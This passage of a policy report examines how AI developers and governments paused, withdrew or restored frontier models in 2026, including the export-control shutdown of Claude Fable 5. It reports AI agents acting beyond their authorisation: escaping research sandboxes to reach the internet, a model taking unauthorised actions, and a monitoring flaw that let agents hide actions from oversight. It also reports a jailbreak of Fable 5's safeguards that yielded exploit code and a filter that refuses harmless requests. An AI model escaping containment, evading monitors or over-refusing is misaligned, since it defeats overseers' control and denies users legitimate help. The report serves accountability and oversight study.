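- **A stop that has been used or tested.** An independent observer should have watched the use or test. Otherwise, the company should admit that neither has happened.

A company gets no extra credit for stopping often, because frequent stops may mean either that supervisors are alert or that earlier checks are poor. Rosenbacke and colleagues are more interested in decisions that changed after a challenge, since such a change can make a formal stop unnecessary. They would rather a company write "we have not yet stopped anything" than describe a process. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they could benefit if companies adopted the idea. That is a reason to examine the tools carefully, but anyone can apply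 the test without them.

The table applies it to the companies' frameworks and public statements.

| Company | Named owner | Date | Number | Stop used or tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | By title only: the chief executive or his delegate | April 2025 | None for release decisions; 30 minutes to clear a monitoring alert | Managers have stopped training; whether the board committee has used its power is confidential |
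| Anthropic | By title only: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | July 2026 | None for challenged decisions | Managers have stopped training and delayed releases |
| Google DeepMind | None; internal bodies decide | September 2025 | None for challenged decisions | No example in the framework |
| Meta | None; a leadership team decides | February 2025 | None for challenged decisions | No example in the framework |

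None of the four passes, though OpenAI and Anthropic come closest, since their chief executives are well known and both companies have stopped work before. They could add a name in a few minutes. The number would be harder to provide, because a company would have to record challenges as staff make them, including those that managers reject.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern and gives its teams another 30 minutes to clear it, so a run could continue for about an hour after detection. The company could easily test whether the delay is longer in practice by sending the teams a realistic alert without warning while an outside observer timed how long they took to pause the run.

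A company can pass this test and still make bad decisions. For example, a chief executive with a large financial interest in a release counts as a named owner. The test is useful because it shows whether outsiders can hold someone responsible, but they also need to know whether that person was free to refuse.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's August slowdown began with its evaluators. Their results over a few days, together with expert assessments, led the company to conclude on the night of 6 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the next day that the company could not rule this out. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had told the administration about the delay voluntarily. The public did not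 learn who had argued for or against the decision.

The attack on Hugging Face was the second trigger for the two-week training pause. Immediately afterward, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided for each type of work whether it could safely resume. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack specifically, although its post named the attack as one of two developments behind the slowdown. Whether OpenAI was responding only to that attack matters for the restart, because repairing the fault behind one incident is a much smaller job than making training safe for models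 like Astra.

It is also unclear who ordered the pause. OpenAI's posts use "we" throughout. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) quotes a public message in which Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment. He presumably approved the pause, but these sources don't show whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it or whether anyone on the board had a say.

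Forlini reports that experts told Fortune the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Neither figure includes the value of lost research time, which may well be larger.

OpenAI restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It wrote those requirements itself and judged that it had met them. Four days later, it acknowledged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Forlini notes that OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the July attack when it announced the pause, so outsiders could hardly judge whether the new protections were adequate.

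The September pause had a clearer trigger. On 20 September, a research model accessed the internet without authorisation. OpenAI then had AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and some succeeded, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed work on 1 October.

The public did not hear that the pause had ended until 23 October, 22 days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI justified restarting by saying it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, as quoted in The Tribune. Routes that are harder to exploit may remain, and difficulty is a weak safeguard against models that OpenAI itself rates as Critical for cybersecurity.

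Outsiders could verify one result of the exercise, a flaw the agents found in a widely used compression tool. After OpenAI reported it, the tool's maintainers published updated versions and a public record of the flaw. The rest was harder for outsiders to check. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported several weaknesses from their pilot review at OpenAI earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the repairs. The 30-minute rule also depends on this monitoring, because staff can respond only to alerts they receive.

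The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest parallel to Challenger, except that this time the objections stopped the release. KTVU reports that OpenAI halted it on 28 September because of safety concerns raised by its own researchers. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Customers never got the finished model and waited 50 days for GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders could see that the release didn't happen, but they could not examine the model or find out how many researchers had objected, to whom, or who agreed with them. The case would be a good first entry in a public count of decisions that changed after a challenge.

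### Anthropic's pauses

According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Anthropic also paused some training work on unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it had reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The company disclosed the pause around the end of August.

Anthropic's own pause was probably already under way on 14 August, when the company said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios contrasted this statement with OpenAI's slowdown and called it a reversal of the companies' usual roles. Anthropic's statement and the account of its pause can both be true, since the statement was about what the safeguards would make unnecessary and the pause applied to particular unreleased models. But outsiders who followed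 the company's statements that month would probably have guessed that it had not paused, and they could not check a pause they did not know about.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that during the pause, about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, while product teams stopped developing new features. Pretraining researchers worked on safeguards. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its old job. Staff who wanted to get back to their own projects therefore had a reason to finish the repairs, and perhaps also to declare them finished early. Anthropic set the criteria, and no outside body certified that the teams had met them.

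Amodei announced the November measures under his own name, so there is little doubt that he answers for them. Johnson quotes him as saying that Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models, one of the two main measures, because it had found that its misuse classifiers fell short of the standard it thought more capable models needed. The other, a delay to pretraining, followed no particular incident or concern. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei wanted the company to hold itself to "a higher standard of safety". Scripps News reported that Anthropic would use the six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and set up new computing systems that better protect model weights.

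Amodei called six weeks substantial because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over Chinese ones seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If the nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks is nearly half of Anthropic's lead. It is about an eighth to a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months over Chinese developers. Investors did not seem worried, as WPXI reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading proves little, especially less than two weeks after a stock market debut, but it is some evidence against the claim that shareholders will always punish a company for waiting.

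No specific event triggered the pretraining delay, so Anthropic has no specific problem it must fix before ending it. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January, but he did not say what would satisfy him. METR's researchers inside the company might be able to confirm in January what had changed, if Anthropic let them and they chose to report it, but they cannot extend the delay themselves.

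### What the Columbia inquiry recommended

After Challenger, the Rogers Commission recommended a safety office that reported directly to the head of NASA. The agency created one, but the shuttle programme went on paying for much of its own safety work. On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, and another seven people died. Insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. While the crew were in orbit, engineers had asked for pictures of the damaged area, but managers had not obtained them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers once again had to prove the situation was unsafe.

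The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be funded directly by NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for the shuttle's schedule or costs. The authority would be responsible for the technical requirements, and only it could grant exceptions to them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch.

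Each of these powers would fill a gap at the AI companies. At OpenAI, a separate authority that classified anomalies might have investigated May's unauthorised traffic before July, although it could also have missed its significance. An authority that verified readiness would have had to agree before OpenAI restarted its training run on 28 August or resumed work on 1 October. If only that authority could grant exceptions, a chief executive could not relax a security requirement because a release was late.

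NASA's engineers could write requirements for a shuttle whose design stayed largely the same for decades, but AI developers are still working out what their requirements should be. An independent authority at an AI company would therefore have to rely more on judgement than one at NASA, which makes its decisions easier to dispute. It would also need some of the company's best researchers, who might prefer to build models.

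NASA gave its engineers and safety officials more independence. Before the shuttle Discovery's launch in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded a "no-go" because of the risk that more foam would break off. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He explained publicly that the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle, so he judged that he was mainly risking the vehicle and the programme. The two officials did not appeal, and Discovery returned safely.

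Griffin heard the objection and answered it, and everyone knew the decision was his. The safe landing does not show that he was right, just as one disaster would not show that every objection is right. OpenAI's leadership can already reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. If it had to publish each rejection, with the reason and the name of the person responsible, it could still go ahead, but people outside the company would know it had overruled the group.

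## How the US government withdrew Claude Fable 5 and let it return

The US government forced Claude Fable 5 off the market three days after Anthropic launched it. The government used export controls, the rules on what American companies may supply to foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of those rules against a particular frontier model.

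### From launch to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went to the public with heavy safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in important software. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that the government had not objected.

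Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about it, and they sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of every developer's frontier models. Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

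The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take down both versions, with no details of the threat. Cai and Haslett (2026) report in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that Amodei then joined three calls with senior officials. He argued that the bypass was narrow and much less serious than one that would remove all the safeguards. He did not persuade Bessent or Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

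At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to let any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use either model anywhere in the world. Americans could still lawfully use both. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

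Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, and allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use it too. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that Fable 5 stayed restricted and that Lutnick could change the list at any time. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026), and Anthropic restored access the next day.

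### What the evidence shows

Everyone agrees that Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration.

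If that is right, Fable 5 gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, and withdrawing it prevented very little harm. But Anthropic's test covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. Weaker models can find easy flaws, but this does not show what Fable 5 would have done with harder ones once someone had bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos but describes no test on harder software.

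The company's account also changed a little. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on 12 June, described the flaws as minor and already known, and didn't mention the code for exploiting one. On 30 June the company disclosed the code but called the work routine defence. Days later, it published a list of what Fable 5's filters were meant to block, and put developing exploits in the second most dangerous of four categories. Demonstrating an exploit for one simple flaw may well be harmless, but it is at least the kind of thing the company had meant to prevent.

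The government has explained itself much less. Lutnick's letter gave no reason beyond the laws it cited, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. One anonymous official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt it had "proof". Another blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concern, according to Lawrence's (2026) *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

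The fullest account on the record came in July from Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). S&P Global (2026) reported that he told a House committee the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessing models was CAISI's job. It is still unclear what CAISI knew on 12 June.

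| Claim | Who makes it | Support from others |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards | Amazon | Anthropic and the government agree |
| Weaker models could do the same things | Anthropic | One outside expert who read Amazon's report thought the government had overreacted |
| The technique exposed nothing unique to Mythos | Anthropic | None public |
| A new filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | None public |
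| CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong | Anthropic | Lutnick confirmed that the government had analysed and approved Fable 5, but not this verdict |
| The bypass was a serious threat to national security | Administration officials | None public |

The outside expert is Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security. Anthropic showed her the report. CAISI's assessment matters most because, if Anthropic quotes it fairly, the government's own testers admired safeguards that the government had treated as inadequate. But even very strong safeguards can have a weakness, and CAISI may have said more than Anthropic chose to quote.

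The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also mentions concern about unauthorised Chinese access. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 due to receive Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. According to the Post, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked.

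This would explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and was not available to the public. It also weakens Anthropic's main defence, because a test showing that weaker models can repeat Amazon's results does not show whether Mythos was reaching the wrong people. But officials did not make this case publicly, so outsiders could not check it.

### How the decision was made

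The government acted fast. The models were offline about a day after Jassy's call, though the matter involved the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the White House.

It did this with an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation, and violating it can lead to criminal penalties. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed this letter and said the law did not require them to. Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One covers interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other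 covers products that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Lawyers doubt that using a model on someone else's server is an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the server. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power to regulate it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the military-intelligence rule applies only to specified countries, but Lutnick's letter covered foreigners from every country.

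The government could reply that giving access to a model counts as handing over technology, because a foreign company can copy some of the model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers could be controlled technical information, and he considers the government's legal basis plausible. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The government lifted the controls a week later.

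Even if the order was lawful, it was poorly suited to dealing with the bypass. An export rule restricts people by nationality rather than by what they are doing. As written, the order left an American criminal free to exploit the bypass and barred a Canadian hospital's security team from using the model to protect patients. It became a general shutdown only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones. Officials had asked for a general shutdown at 1 p.m., so they probably did not object to that result.

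Whether the shutdown was proportionate depends on how much harm Fable 5 could do beyond what attackers' existing tools already allowed. Only that extra harm should count as *H* in the rule for waiting. There were also milder options. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, sets out responses that range from patching a single bypass, through wider repairs and identity checks, to cutting off public access. The government went almost straight to cutting off access. Anthropic might have compromised by temporarily sending all cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, but neither side's account mentions such an offer.

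Anthropic got ninety minutes' notice, which was very little for a product it says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and its users got no notice at all. Anthropic did have some chance to respond, because Amazon had already told it about the bypass and Anthropic's chief executive spoke directly to the officials making the decision. But the company received only verbal evidence, and it could hardly rebut an NSA assessment it had not seen.

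The process for lifting the controls was the weakest part, because a company that does not know what it has to fix can only negotiate. Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence but left the requirement in force "until further notice". In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from the office of Rep. Liccardo, two Democrats and two Republicans asked him on 18 June what criteria he would use to lift the controls, how long this would take and who would decide.

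### The terms of the return

According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick wrote in his letter of 30 June that Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own announcement is more specific. The company promised to give designated agencies early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, so that the agencies can test the models and their safeguards before general release. It also promised to warn officials quickly about serious bypasses of safeguards, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry-wide standard.

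Early testing of the safeguards is probably the most useful of these, though Anthropic reported that the government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The new terms would have prevented the June dispute only if the testers had found the same bypass and the two sides had agreed on how serious it was.

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter includes no criteria for doing so, no promise of notice and no right of appeal. Executive Order 14409, signed ten days before the shutdown, had disclaimed any compulsory licensing of AI models. Yet Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary process. Developers that saw Anthropic lose its best product for 18 days will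 probably treat that process as mandatory.

### What users lost

Companies that had built Fable 5 into their work lost access to it overnight. Other Claude models stayed available, but switching takes time, and the law firm Steptoe advised clients not to let anything critical depend on a single model. Many contracts did not cover an interruption of this kind. Spencer Fane, another law firm, notes that an 18-day loss of access falls between a brief outage, for which customers usually get a credit, and a failure long enough to let them cancel.

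Security teams had the most to lose, because they were using the models to find flaws before attackers did. In an open letter that Steptoe quotes, a group led by the security expert Alex Stamos complained that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". The order also hindered the repair, because Anthropic's foreign researchers without a licence could not lawfully use Mythos 5 for two weeks, or Fable 5 until the controls ended.

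Some of the damage outlasted the controls. Lawfare describes a loss of trust among users abroad and reports that the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as free from the risk of export controls. Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers worldwide to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate. The shutdown was meant to keep a dangerous ability under control, but it may have encouraged some customers to choose open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

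Anthropic trained a new filter against the reported bypass technique, but the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article that discloses a tie to Amazon's board, reports complaints that the returned model was more restricted in coding and refused basic biology questions. Anthropic promised to refine the filter. It had published the filter's success rate against the bypass but not how often it blocks harmless requests, so outsiders can't judge whether the added protection justifies the extra refusals.

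### Whether to act first

If a government waits until it is certain that a released model is dangerous, an attack may come first. Fable 5 was already in public use, and someone had shown that its safeguards could fail. The government could reverse a shutdown, but the damage from a break-in at a bank or a power company might be permanent. Amazon, the source of the warning, also had a reason to keep quiet, because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Officials had apparently tried persuasion first. One called the controls a last resort after hours of begging, according to Politico reporting quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The worry also crossed party lines, with Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, agreeing with the administration, according to Steptoe.

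Critics reply that a bypass alone is not an emergency, because every model has some. According to CNAS, UK AISI took six hours in April to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one that works across many kinds of forbidden request. Anthropic says nobody had reported one for Fable 5 by the end of June. An administration official told Axios that other models were not as capable as Mythos. That would justify treating them differently, but it also means the government was relying on Fable 5's general capability, which it had known about before the launch.

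The administration was also already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic when it issued the order. It had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. This does not prove that the June order was revenge, and the White House also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to approved partners at first. But when officials act without publishing their reasons, people can only guess at the motive. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* favors AI oversight but makes the same case, objecting that the administration chose the fastest and least accountable tool it had.

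Acting on private warnings could also create bad incentives. If a call to the White House can take a rival's product off the market, companies have a reason to make such calls, and developers have a reason to keep outside testers away. Amazon's investment makes it unlikely that it called to hurt a competitor, but the public does not know who the other five callers were.

On balance, the case for acting first justifies a short shutdown much better than a long one. On the Friday night, officials could reasonably have thought that a few days without Fable 5 would do less harm than wrongly leaving it available. The main factual question was whether weaker models could do the same things, and a government laboratory with the report and the models could probably have answered it within a week. After that, the government needed to publish a reason for continuing the shutdown, and it never did.

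### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble on 12 June was that the two sides had no common way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in early July. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four measures and add up the scores to find its level.

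| Measure | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could do the same with existing tools | The output greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of use in an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works at the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

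If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum rating. Assessors can raise it if, for example, the jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or nobody could repair the weakness soon.

Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that came to light in December 2021. A jailbreak would have scored high if it let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could, but today it would be CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. This method is sensible for deciding what to repair first. But it also means that when a competitor releases a powerful model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models are rated less severe, even though the world has become more dangerous.

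By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the capability gain was zero, so the company's own scale would have rated the incident that shut down Fable 5 at the lowest level. Officials who thought the technique unlocked dangerous abilities would have rated it higher. Using the scale would not have settled the disagreement, but it would have narrowed it to the size of the capability gain, which a laboratory could test.

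CNAS proposes similar measures but wants CAISI and the NSA to carry them out. The agencies would receive each report, reproduce the jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and grade it, and the government would match its response to the grade. This addresses the main weakness of Anthropic's version, which is that a developer can grade jailbreaks of its own products.

Anthropic is drafting its scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. In late November the company still described it on its page as an early draft, and no other developer or government appears to have adopted it.

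## What powers governments have to block, delay or recall a model

US officials used export rules against Fable 5 partly because they had few other legal powers. Congress has given no agency specific power to halt a frontier model for being dangerous. The European Union has given that power to its executive, the European Commission. China requires developers to register most public AI services before launch, and Britain has no law of either kind.

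| Law or policy | Who may act | On what finding | How fast | Appeal | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Executive Order 14409 | The NSA director, who can designate a model but not block it | Cyber abilities above a classified threshold | Up to 30 days of voluntary access | None under the order | Largely secret |
| US, export controls | The Commerce Department | A threat to national security | Hours | Very limited | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
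| California, New York and Illinois | State officials, who can penalise a developer but do not approve models | A breach of duties to publish, report or hire auditors | After the breach | State courts | New York's law starts in January 2027 |
| European Union | The Commission | That the step is "necessary and appropriate" | At least 10 working days for the developer to reply, unless the case is urgent | EU courts | In force only since August 2026 |
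| United Kingdom | Nobody, under any AI law | None | None | None | Voluntary testing |
| China | The internet regulator | That the service has not met the registration standard | Before public launch | Official review, then the courts | Hundreds of services registered |

### The voluntary system in Washington

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is the closest thing the United States has to a national review of frontier models. Under the order, agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA then decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may help officials choose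 those partners. The public may wait much longer, because the 30 days come before the limited release.

Developers cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking (Breaking Defense, 2026), though the rest of the system is voluntary. But the NSA can hardly test an unreleased model unless its developer shares it, so the most useful tests still depend on the developer's cooperation.

Under the order's licensing clause, this part of the order cannot be read as permission to create a compulsory licence, but the clause doesn't forbid one. Another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, so the Commerce Department could impose a licence requirement on Fable 5 ten days later, under a different law, without contradicting the order. The order also gives companies no rights that they can enforce against the government, so a developer that disputes a designation cannot appeal under the order.

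Agencies had until 1 August to set up the tests and the access scheme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order did not define a covered frontier model and provided no new money. The researchers warned that the review could miss a dangerous model if its developer declined to take part or if the government's criteria were too narrow. Thirty days would also be too short for a study like METR's 11-week study of Anthropic.

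Because the threshold is secret, outsiders have little way of knowing which models the NSA has designated or whether a review has changed a release. The visible cases look like bargaining. The White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners at first, and in August OpenAI told officials, unprompted, that it was slowing Astra. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) describes the system as voluntary in form. After the Fable 5 shutdown, though, few developers can have felt free to ignore it.

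The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, it calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on what models can do, and it seems to have no legal force. Trump presented it as industry self-regulation.

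Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI.) Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the Force has 120 days to assess the risks, examine existing law and recommend what the government should do. At its first meeting, in mid-October, it adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to look at cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). It also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). El Cronista found nothing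 in the documents released by early October that gave the Force a role in enforcing the Accord, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that did not comply.

On 3 December, officials met the Accord's signatories and agreed dates for more specific commitments, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for these controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The Force's 120 days end on 1 February if they began with Trump's announcement, or around 12 February if they began with the first meeting. The Force will therefore have at most two weeks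 after the January deadline to check whether the companies met their commitments before it advises on whether the country needs a law.

Clayton has rejected a pause on more advanced models and argues that consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI. Those laws mostly compensate people after a product has hurt them. The threat of large damages may make a developer more careful, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to review a model and delay its release.

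### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but usually requires reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026).

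None of these laws requires a developer to get a state official's approval before release. A stricter California bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but it was dropped in negotiations with the governor. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, finds that across the states, the strictest bills failed, while those that mirrored what companies already did became law.

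State officials have used bargaining to get closer to the power to stop a release. In 2025, OpenAI needed the consent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware to restructure, and they used this leverage to secure the board committee's power to halt a release. But that power rests with OpenAI's own committee, and other developers have made no such agreement.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act grants the most complete set of powers. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, so officials may hear about a model before its training ends.

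The Commission can demand documents. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself and require access to it, including the source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by issuing a formal alert. The Commission can then tell the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

EU law sets a looser test for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model than for the milder step of requiring safety measures. The Commission may require safety measures only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. Restriction, withdrawal and recall need only meet the general condition of being "necessary and appropriate". But EU courts require official measures to be proportionate, so a judge would probably expect strong grounds for a recall.

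The Act calls these measures requests, but a company that refuses one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. A developer that expected to earn more than the fine from a model might choose to pay it.

Developers have much better protection than Anthropic had in June. The Commission must give its reasons and normally allow at least 10 working days for a reply. If the matter is too urgent for that, the Commission must hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards. The developer can then challenge the order in the EU's courts, but it stays in force unless a judge suspends it. An ordinary case that begins with an evaluation would take weeks at least, and a cautiously handled one could easily take longer than the 75 days between OpenAI's two Astra releases.

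A bigger gap is that the Act mostly applies once a model is on the European market. It exempts research and testing before that point, and purely internal use can also fall outside it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in a test, so the Commission's powers might not have covered them. A recall may have little effect on a developer that keeps its strongest model for its own research.

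European authorities have stopped an AI product before, under a different law. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked Italian users of ChatGPT within about a day. Less than two weeks later the authority published a list of changes OpenAI had to make, including checks on users' ages. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. The block lasted longer than Fable 5's, so publishing conditions doesn't guarantee a quick return, but OpenAI knew what it had to do. The case also shows that a regulator with a general power can act on a model long before there is a law about models. The authority's powers covered privacy, though, so they wouldn't reach a model that complied with privacy law but was very good at hacking into banks.

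### Britain and China

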